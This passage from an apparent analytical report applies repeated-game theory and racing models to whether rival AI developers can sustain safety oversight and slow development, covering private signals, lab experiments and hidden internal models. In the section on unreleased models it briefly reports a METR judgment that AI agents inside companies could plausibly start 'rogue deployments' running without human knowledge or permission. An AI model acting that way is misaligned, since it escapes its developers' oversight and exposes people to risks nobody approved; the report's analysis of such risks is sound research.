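| 10% | 0.54 | 93% | 2.88 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 80% | 2.67 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 56% | 2.25 |
| Above 31% | No probability works | – | – |

As errors become more common, a defection changes B's signal less often, so B has to react more strongly to each bad signal. At an error rate of about 31%, B would have to defect after every bad signal, and beyond that no reaction is strong enough. More patience hardly helps, since the limit is 33% even for a developer that does not discount the future at all. Longer punishments don't help either, because the strategy has to keep the rival indifferent during the punishment as well.

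When missed defections and false alarms have different rates, q, the chance of detecting a defection, must exceed f, the chance of a false alarm, by at least 0.37. This is much stricter than the condition for a shared signal, under which two developers could sustain cooperation with q = 0.1 and f = 0.01. If each developer has only its own evidence and detects one defection in ten, this strategy cannot work, even if neither ever wrongly suspects the other.

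### How easily the balance is upset

The example assumes that both developers know the error rate and each other's discount factor exactly. Suppose A chooses r = 0.54 believing that signals are wrong 10% of the time, but the true rate is 12%. By defecting, B then loses only 0.95 in the next period, less than the 1 it gains, so it should always defect. If instead B is slightly more patient than A thought, with a discount factor of 0.95, it loses 1.06 by defecting. B should then cooperate even after bad signals, which leaves A free to weaken its oversight. These differences are small, and a developer with other reasons to be careful might ignore them, but the agreement would then depend on those other reasons.

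*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, by Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, studies strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor, so players don't need to know exactly how patient the others are. When players receive independent private signals, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round.

Even if the numbers are right, a developer gains nothing by choosing the correct probability. After a bad signal, A does equally well by cooperating always, never or 54% of the time. It has to choose 54% only to keep B from defecting.

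Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, shows the consequence in a large population of randomly paired players. Suppose that nearly all of them use the strategy above, and a few start defecting in every period. Against the majority, the defectors earn 2.875 per period, exactly what the majority earn against each other. When two defectors meet, each earns 1, whereas a majority player that meets a defector earns only 0.375. So the defectors do slightly better on average, and their strategy spreads. Heller proves that in the prisoner's dilemma every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation has a weakness of this kind. He leaves open whether some undiscovered strategy could support stable cooperation with independent signals and no communication.

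The result is a reason to doubt that competitors would reach such an equilibrium by trial and error, or stay in it, even though AI companies are few and do not copy whichever strategy earned the most last year.

### What the folk theorems promise

Later work showed that private evidence rarely rules out cooperation in principle. A folk theorem is a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved one in 2006 for a wide class of games with almost perfect monitoring. Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) proved one for nearly all two-player games, as long as each player's signal can take enough different values. The players don't have to talk to each other. An earlier version of Sugaya's work had shown that the theorem holds even when monitoring is very poor, which economists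 had not expected, according to Awaya and Krishna.

In both proofs, the players use some periods to tell each other what they have observed, by cooperating or defecting. If enough periods remain, the payoff they lose by doing this is negligible. But two AI developers would have to raise and lower their oversight in a prearranged pattern, and each would have to read the other's pattern through the same unreliable signals that made cooperation difficult. They would also run real risks whenever the message required less oversight.

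The theorems also hold signal quality fixed and describe what happens as players become more and more patient. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) allows both to change. It derives a limit on the strength of players' incentives, which depends on their discounting, the precision of the monitoring and how much their payoffs vary. The limit applies to both public and private signals. This approach is more relevant to AI developers, because a company that expects the contest to be decided within a few years cannot make up for poor evidence by waiting for more.

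### Telling each other what they have seen

Players who each see only a private signal can create a common record by announcing their signals publicly, which lets them agree on when to punish. Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved folk theorems for games with such announcements in 1998.

A player could lie, but Heller explains that in these equilibria it would neither gain nor lose by doing so, whatever the other reports. This indifference is less of a problem than in the belief-free case, because players strictly prefer the equilibrium action. A player can therefore deviate without loss only in what it reports, and Heller argues that this makes the equilibria stable.

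In Awaya and Krishna's model of secret price cuts, reports that nobody can check may still expose cheating. Two firms' sales are more closely correlated when they charge similar prices than when one undercuts the other. The firms report their sales to each other every period and stop cooperating if the reports differ too much. A firm that has secretly cut its price would like to match its rival's report but can no longer predict it. Noisier sales make that prediction harder, so noise helps to deter cheating in this model. At some fixed discount factors, the firms earn more by exchanging reports than they could in any equilibrium without communication.

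For example, two AI developers could compare how often their models attempt some forbidden action. This would work only if the rates moved together while both developers were careful and diverged when one was not. AI models differ from one another more than batches of citric acid do, and a developer might change its training for reasons unrelated to safety. Unlike the firms in the theoretical model, the developers would first have to learn how closely their rates should agree.

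Communication may also matter less when developers get most of their evidence from the same essays, leaks and published tests, because each can then be fairly sure of what the others know. Heller cites work by George Mailath and Stephen Morris showing that when private signals are almost perfectly correlated, strategies designed for public signals remain in equilibrium if they depend only on a limited number of past periods. A punishment that ends after two periods is therefore easier to adapt to this setting than a permanent one, which depends on the whole history.

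However, antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other, which is one reason economists have worked so hard on cooperation without communication.

### Paying for a closer look

So far, the developers have had to rely on whatever signals they happened to receive. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004; journal version 2008) studies games in which a player can also pay to learn exactly what another player did in the current period. Nobody else can tell whether the player looked. The paper proves a folk theorem for any finite cost of looking.

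Ordinary trigger strategies also fail here. If B is certain to cooperate, A learns nothing by checking and will not pay to do it, so B can defect unobserved. Under the belief-free strategy, A has no reason to pay either, because defecting is among its best options in the next period whatever B did. A player will pay to check only if it is uncertain what it will find and the answer would change what it should do next.

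Miyagawa and colleagues construct strategies that meet both conditions in occasional periods of checking. The players don't check most of the time, so the average cost is low even if a single check is expensive. If checking costs more, the players only have to be more patient.

This is encouraging for any scheme in which inspections are expensive but rare. It also suggests that a developer that is certain of its rival's good conduct will be tempted to stop checking, so an agreement might have to require inspections instead of leaving them to each company's judgement. However, the theorem assumes that each party can pay for an accurate look at the other and that the other cannot prevent it. An AI company can inspect how its competitor reviews code only if the competitor lets someone in, and the competitor will then know that it is being inspected.

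### What people do in the laboratory

Most players in a real dispute have never heard of these equilibria. Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a New York University laboratory. After every round, each pair had a 90% chance of playing another, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9. They divided the subjects among three conditions with the same expected payoffs. In the first, each player saw exactly what the other had done. In the second, both saw the same pair of signals, each of which was wrong 10% of the time. In the third, each player saw only their own signal about the other, with the same error rate. When a game ended, the players learned its full history and got a new partner.

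| Condition | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | 65% | 46% | 41% |
| Public signals | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Private signals | 61% | 46% | 47% |

The first two columns cover the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience. Players cooperated as often with private signals as under perfect monitoring, and their cooperation rate over all rounds was not statistically significantly different from the rate with public signals. Cooperation therefore did not collapse, although the theory might lead one to expect that it would. But 46% is far below the 93% that the belief-free strategy can achieve in the example above, even though the payoffs there are a little less favourable to cooperation.

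The players seem to have coped with errors by being lenient, meaning they gave the other player another chance after a single bad signal. Aoyagi and colleagues estimated which strategies best described the players' choices, and lenient ones accounted for 33% of players under perfect monitoring, 48% with public signals and 51% with private ones. With private signals, about a fifth of players seemed to keep a rough running count of good and bad signals, and about a tenth stopped cooperating permanently only after three bad signals in a row. The most common single strategy with private signals, at 27%, was still to defect in every round. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette conclude in the version published in 2019 that players' changes in strategy reduce the harm noise does to their joint payoffs.

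Leniency makes sense because it makes mistaken punishment less likely. Suppose that signals are wrong 10% of the time and a player punishes only after two bad signals in a row. Any two given signals about an innocent rival are both bad 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single signal. If the rival defects in both periods, both signals are bad 81% of the time. But a rival that defects once and then returns to cooperating is punished only about 17% of the time, compared with 90% if one bad signal were enough. Leniency therefore works well against lasting defection, such as disbanding a review team, but badly against occasional lapses, such as skipping a single round of tests to meet a launch date.

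These players were not using the belief-free strategy. In that equilibrium, players react more strongly to a bad signal when signals are less reliable, as the table of error rates showed. With the experiment's payoffs, cooperation should have been 29 percentage points lower after a bad signal than after a good one under perfect monitoring, and about 37 points lower in the other two conditions. The actual gap was 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 with public signals and 30 with private ones, so players followed the more natural rule of giving more weight to better evidence. Aoyagi and colleagues mention that another experiment on private signals, by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama, also found stronger reactions to more accurate signals.

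Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had found similar leniency in 2012, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. In their experiment, errors sometimes changed the players' actions, and both players saw the resulting actions but not each other's intended ones. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, these players considered several past rounds when choosing what to do. They were also more lenient than players under perfect monitoring, and more forgiving, meaning more willing to return to cooperation after a punishment.

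Noise seems to lower cooperation in some settings but not in others. Fudenberg and his co-authors saw overall cooperation rise when they introduced a small amount of noise. But in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008) found that players earned less as a shared signal became noisier. The players earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise, but more than the maximum when there was a lot.

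### Experiments with talk

Communication has large effects in the laboratory, but they depend on when players talk. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let players chat freely, either once before the game or before every round, in a game that continued with probability 0.8 after each round. Under perfect monitoring, a single conversation was enough for high and stable cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, report that it raised the cooperation rate by 53 percentage points. With noisy signals, a conversation at the start also produced high cooperation in the first round, but the rate then fell steadily and substantially.

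Talking before every round brought further gains, because players could return to agreements they had left incomplete. Anwar and Georgalos report that under this arrangement, 94% to 100% of Dvorak and Fehrler's subjects, depending on the kind of monitoring, used lenient and forgiving strategies. For AI developers, this suggests that regular meetings where they could explain suspicious events would help more than one joint declaration.

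Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, found that messages in noisy repeated games increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high but reduced it when the returns were lower. Players who already had a selfish reason to cooperate could use messages to sort out misunderstandings, but messages could not give other players such a reason.

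Anwar and Georgalos used Dvorak and Fehrler's payoffs in a game without noise. Most of the 234 participants played against the AI model GPT-5.2, and the rest played against another person. A conversation before the game raised participants' cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time when their partner defected. An agreement that depends on threats could therefore be weaker than it sounds.

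Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested the idea behind Awaya and Krishna's model. Both players saw the same two signals about their actions, each wrong 20% of the time. In one condition, the signals always matched if the players had taken the same action and were independent if they had not, so a mismatch meant that one player had defected. In theory, players could use this information to sustain full cooperation, whereas with independent signals no equilibrium based on the public signals allowed any cooperation.

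More than half of the players in the first condition understood the clue and used it, most of them by ending cooperation permanently after a mismatch. Yet they cooperated no more often than the control group. Their harsh response set off many punishments, while the players without the clue gave each other the benefit of the doubt. Bao and colleagues made all signals public, so nobody could lie about them. Two companies that exchanged their own incident figures would face both the same problem of overreaction and the problem of dishonest reports.

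### From students to companies

The leniency in these experiments is good evidence that people can cooperate without solving the equations, and that they do not treat every bad signal as a betrayal. It is weaker evidence about companies. The experimenters told the subjects the error rate, but an AI developer that hears a rumour about a rival has to guess how often such rumours are false. Its managers may also believe the worst because it would justify a decision they already want to make.

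The stakes were also small and evenly balanced. A subject who gave a partner a second chance risked a few cents, and no one could win the whole game by defecting. Leniency does much more harm if the rival uses the extra time to gain a permanent lead. A company's response also has to pass through lawyers, directors and investors, who may disagree about what the evidence shows.

Finally, nearly all of this work is about pairs. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people in groups of 6 or 14 played a new partner from the group in every round. Players saw what their own partner did but not what the other pairs did. Cooperation was possible in theory, because a single defection could spread distrust through the whole group and eventually hurt the person who started it, but the players could not sustain cooperation. Unlike these players, AI companies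 know whom they are dealing with and can respond to a specific rival. But if a developer weakens its oversight because it suspects one competitor, the others may see that it has done so without knowing why.

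## Two AI firms that cannot see each other's unreleased models

In the games with private signals, a developer could be wrong about what its rival had done. AI companies may also face a simpler problem, in that they learn accurately how capable a rival's model is, but only when the rival releases it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down together without government intervention, and how much harder this delay in information makes it for them to do so.

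### Capability, safety and shared disaster

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm that has paused can resume at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past development, so it never falls. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability.

The safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions are ready for. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can influence. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ per unit of time, which may increase with the distance above the threshold. Existing capabilities cause the risk, so pausing does not remove it until the threshold has caught up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever was ahead.

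Before any disaster, a firm with capability Aᵢ and a rival with capability Aⱼ earns

$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$$

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance equally. They discount future profits at rate r, and development itself costs nothing.

When firms pace, they develop at speed g and stay exactly on the threshold, where there is no risk. Suppose for now that each firm sees the other's capability at all times. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a defector always got one period of the temptation payoff before anyone could respond. Here a firm that starts racing gets no head start, because its rival can start racing at the same moment. Pacing still requires each firm to expect the other to hold back.

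### Three levels of risk

With a constant hazard, two comparisons determine what can happen. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β). If only one firm races, its profits grow faster by (1−g)α, because its rival's progress does not hold it back any more than before. Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem divides the possible levels of risk at these two values:

| Hazard λ | What can happen in equilibrium |
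|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Racing only |
| From (1−g)(α−β) to (1−g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Pacing only |

The theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold. If the hazard increases with distance, λ in the table becomes the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the increasing hazard does.

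At low risk, both firms do better if they both race than if they both pace, so they face no dilemma, though the public may. At high risk, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm on the threshold whose rival always races would gain by pacing briefly. The added safety would be worth more than the part of its lead it gave up.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm on the threshold that is slightly ahead. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. At the same level of risk, the firm should slow down if its rival would pace after catching up.

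Firms have more reason to pace themselves when safety progresses faster, because they give up less growth. Patient firms also have more reason to do so if the hazard increases with distance, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. But even in the middle region, firms that start too far above the threshold will not wait to reach it, because during a long pause they would lose growth and remain exposed to disaster.

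### A lead built in secret

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm keeps every model internal for a fixed lag L before deploying it. Once deployed, the model starts to earn profits and create risk, and the rival learns exactly how capable it is. Both firms' deployed models start at the threshold. Each firm paces as long as the other's releases are consistent with pacing, and races forever once they are not.

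A cheater can now race for a time L while its rival is still pacing. By the time the cheater releases its first unexpectedly advanced model, it has a lead of L(1−g). The rival responds by racing too, but it cannot develop faster than the cheater, so it never closes the gap.

With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds$$

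The first integral covers the models that the cheater develops before its rival finds out. The cheater's profits grow at α and shrink at only βg, because the rival is developing slowly. Discounting and the chance of disaster reduce the value of these profits at rates r and λ. In the second integral, the rival races too, so the cheater's profits shrink at β. The factor in front of the second integral is the lasting benefit of the lead.

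Permanent pacing is worth P = 1/(r−g(α−β)), and the firms can sustain it if the value of cheating, B(L), is no greater than P. Since B(L) rises with the lag L, the longest lag they can tolerate is L*, where cheating and pacing are worth the same.

This limit matters only at intermediate risk. When risk is low, a firm prefers racing even if its rival will see it at once. When risk is high, a firm loses by racing even if its rival never finds out, since the growth it gains by racing alone, (1−g)α, does not make up for the hazard. Pacing is then an equilibrium without any threat of retaliation. In between, cheating pays if it stays hidden long enough, but not if the rival sees it immediately. (If the hazard rises with distance, there can be a band near the upper boundary that the proposition does not cover.)

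A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every lag, in the weaker sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan at the outset. If the firms do pace, they never need to punish each other. Green and Porter's cartel had to fight price wars because a low price could result from bad luck rather than cheating, whereas here a release that is too advanced always means the rival has cheated.

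### Why greater danger makes secrecy more tolerable

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The middle region then runs from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1, and pacing is worth 1/(3−0.5) = 0.4. The integrals simplify to

$$B(L)=\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-e^{-(1.5+\lambda)L}\left[\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-\frac{1}{2+\lambda}\right]$$

With λ = 0.75, the value of cheating is 0.364 if the rival sees it immediately and 0.444 if the rival never sees it. This value reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.27.

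| Hazard λ | Value of cheating if seen at once | Value of cheating if never seen | Longest tolerable lag L* | Lead after that lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit | – |

As the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the tolerable lag becomes about seven times longer. Pacing firms take no risk, so pacing is worth 0.4 whatever the hazard. A cheater profits from its lead gradually, and only until a disaster ends everything. The danger therefore deters cheating even if nobody detects it. With a greater hazard, a cheater can expect less time to profit, so it needs a larger lead to make cheating worthwhile. At λ = 0.9, a lead that raises its profits by 36% for as long as it survives is barely enough.

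The time unit in this example is arbitrary. If it were a year, the three intermediate lags would be about one, three and seven months, but the firms would have to give profits a year away only 5% of the weight of today's profits. If it were five years, the lags would run from about five months to three years.

Firms also tolerate more secrecy when safety progress is faster. With λ = 0.6, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases L* from 0.09 to 0.28, because a pacing firm gives up less growth and a cheater builds a smaller lead in the same time. Safety research and transparency can therefore partly replace each other.

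### Patience helps less than in an ordinary repeated game

*Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) studies games in which players face the same choice every period and observe each other's actions accurately but late. In a three-player example that includes the familiar payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation requires a discount factor (δ) of at least 1/3 if all players observe each other immediately, and about 0.41 if two of them observe each other one period late. In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, a δ of at least 0.90 can deter defection even if a defector would earn the temptation payoff for ten periods before its rival responded. Sufficiently patient players can cooperate despite any fixed delay. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to random delays and to some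 cases in which the information may never arrive.

Patience does less to deter cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's race because the cheater keeps its lead after detection. A patient firm cares more about the long race that follows detection, but it also cares more about the extra profits its lead would bring during that race. With λ = 0.75, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 increases the tolerable lag from 0.27 to 0.43. Even at the lowest discount rate the model allows, the tolerable lag is only about 1.15.

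### More firms, and firms that are not level

More than two companies are developing frontier AI, and more competitors probably make secret racing more tempting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each choose once what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In an illustrative scenario, three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

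With two companies, each would spend 11% of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53%. With three, each would spend 50%. With four, each would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%. Each additional company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the total danger that any one of them causes. The second effect depends on the assumption that total danger at a given speed doesn't increase with the number of companies. If each company adds a fixed danger, companies may slow down as others enter, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

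The companies in Gan's model cannot respond to one another over time, so the model has no equivalent of L*. He notes, however, that a company still improves its odds by secretly advancing when all the others comply with a common speed limit.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether one company could start a slowdown by going first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that rivals should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to caution, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Gan finds a weaker response. When one of his three companies cuts its research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three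 made the same cut. Even this partial response is less likely when companies cannot see each other's unreleased AI models, because a company then cannot convince its rivals that it has slowed down.

Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden models also applies only to firms that start at the same level. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. If that firm's models were hidden, the leader would have to guess whether its rival was still catching up or already preparing to overtake.

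### Models that rivals may never see

In the model, every internal AI system is released after the same delay. In practice, a company may keep some systems internal, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a provider can do so for a system's whole lifetime. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public deployment. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, use it to produce cheaper ones and release only those. A rival would then see releases arrive on schedule and still underestimate the company's internal capabilities.

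If the lag never ends, pacing fails throughout the middle region, because cheating that nobody ever sees is worth more than 0.4 at every hazard below 1. This assumes that the cheater can profit from its lead without revealing it, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns nothing from an AI system until it deploys the system.

AI companies benefit from unreleased models. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". If internal models speed up research, a cheater's lead could keep growing even after its rival starts racing. The lags in the table would then be too long.

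Unreleased models can also be dangerous, which weakens the incentive to cheat. METR judged that in early 2026 AI agents inside the four participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, though they could not have made them highly robust. If the hazard begins when a firm develops a model that is too advanced, rather than when it deploys the model, a cheater risks disaster throughout the lag, before it has earned anything from its lead. In the worked example, this makes secret racing worth less than pacing at every hazard between 0.5 and 1, however long the lag.

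That would be reassuring only if companies recognized the danger. A company that believed its internal models were harmless would still be tempted, and its rivals would be exposed to a risk they didn't know about.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. Gan considers the more radical step of companies publishing all their capability findings at once. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But the findings would also reach foreign competitors, which his model leaves out, and companies might keep some research private. Seeing a rival's progress can have other effects when firms cannot resume after stopping, a case Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study separately in *Racing to Ruin*.

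### Disagreement about the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard and the position of the threshold, but AI developers have no such shared knowledge. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, and a scenario in which it is 75% for development at full speed. These figures refer to different circumstances, but the range is wide enough that two competitors could believe they are in different regions of the theorem.

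Suppose the lag is 0.2, and one company puts the hazard at 0.9 while the other puts it at 0.6. Only the second company wants to cheat, and if the first knows the second's estimate, it has no reason to expect restraint. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to keep its least worried member from cheating. If that member puts the hazard below 0.5, no amount of transparency will be enough.

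Uncertainty can also make firms more cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm may delay deployment to learn from what happens to its rivals. They also find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar.

The severity of a disaster matters as much as its probability. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs both firms everything they would have earned. Suppose instead that each disaster halves their profits and leaves them in business. To firms that care about expected profit, a hazard of 0.9 would then be equivalent to one of 0.45, which falls in the region where only racing is possible. A company might also expect the government to rescue it, or the rival that caused the accident to bear most of the cost.

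In this model, a disaster that killed many people but left the industry profitable would therefore do little to deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered losses to society.

### When the hidden act is cutting review

Fudenberg and Koh's firms hide how capable their models are, not how carefully they oversee them. Charnock and colleagues treat the two separately, because how a company controls a model internally matters even when the model is publicly available.

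Once a firm deploys a model, customers and rivals can test it and eventually learn what it can do, but they may not learn that the firm cut back its review. They may find out only when an employee speaks out or something goes wrong, or they may never find out.

A rival might notice that the developer was releasing models unusually quickly, but it could not be sure why. Its evidence would then be as ambiguous as a low price was for Green and Porter's cartel, instead of accurate but late.

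The worked example gives a rough idea of how likely discovery must be to deter a company from cutting review. Suppose cutting review gives the company the same speed, and creates the same risk, as racing did. Suppose also that its rival attributes the faster progress to better ideas and keeps pacing unless it discovers the cut, which happens either at once or never. The chance of discovery then has to be at least 83% when λ is 0.6, 55% when it is 0.75 and 23% when it is 0.9. If discovery takes 0.1 time units, the 55% figure rises to 69%. These figures leave out false alarms, which would make pacing less valuable.

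Smaller cuts in oversight may be harder to deter. Skipping one round of review saves a company little time, but fear of disaster won't stop managers who think skipping it adds almost no risk. Managers who think review achieves little are also the most likely to cut it. Many such cuts could add up to a serious risk that no manager chose to take.

Cutting review also undermines the idea of a common safety threshold. In the model, the threshold rises at the same speed for every firm, whatever the firms do. But if review is part of what makes a given level of capability safe, a firm that weakens review lowers its own threshold. Its next AI system could be as capable as its rival expects and still too dangerous to deploy. The rival would keep pacing, believing that both were safe.

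Checking oversight alone has the opposite weakness. Gan considers the White House accord in which six companies promised to police themselves, with internal controls and external audits but no limit on speed. He models only what would happen if the audits led companies to do more safety research, not how well the audits would work. In his model, when each of the three companies raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, they also increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4%.

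## When seeing a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous

Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden AI systems gives firms a reason to show each other their internal progress, but an older paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), found that teams racing to build AI may take bigger risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Researchers still draw on the paper. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, repeats the claim that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. If that were true in general, transparency between AI companies could do more harm than good.

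### Close rivals who know they are close

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

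Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1−e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. It then gets at most s−Δ, compared with (1−e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

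$$s-\Delta \le (1-e)\,s, \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. It would prefer to be safer, but its rival would then overtake it.

If each of two teams knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of x/(1+e), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones.

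For example, let e be 1 and let the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. But if the second team's capability were only 0.4, the leader would see it was safely ahead and take no risk.

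The paper's formulas average over all such cases. For two teams they give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Importance of capability μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, a winner can be dangerous only if it is weak, so the losing team must be weak too. If teams also know their rival's capability, the winner can be dangerous whenever the two are close. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. But knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the danger when enmity and μ are both low, as the fourth row shows, so the original result was already conditional.

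Teams are safest when they don't even know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies that constantly test their models are no longer in it, so the last two columns matter more today. The effect of adding competitors also depends on what teams know. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 12% to 27% if every team knows all the capabilities. If each knows only its own, the chance falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

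However, the model leaves out the main argument for transparency, which is that it helps rivals agree on safety and hold each other to the agreement. Teams in the model choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot make an agreement, check that others are following it or respond to a breach. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

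### When a small lead does not decide the race

Armstrong's winner is always the team with the highest score, even if it leads by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their version, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and state i's chance of winning depends on its score k (capability minus safety) and its rival's:

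$$\Pr(i \text{ wins})=\frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i)+\exp(m k_j)}$$

The number m measures how decisive the race is. Suppose two equal states start at full safety, and one of them accepts a 10% chance of disaster to get ahead. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 2, to 65% if m is 6, and to 88% if m is 20. Armstrong's model is the case where m is infinite.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they are close. The second effect is strong only if a small advantage is worth a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, in which public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

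They illustrate the argument with four historical cases:

| | Small gap behind the leader | Large gap behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

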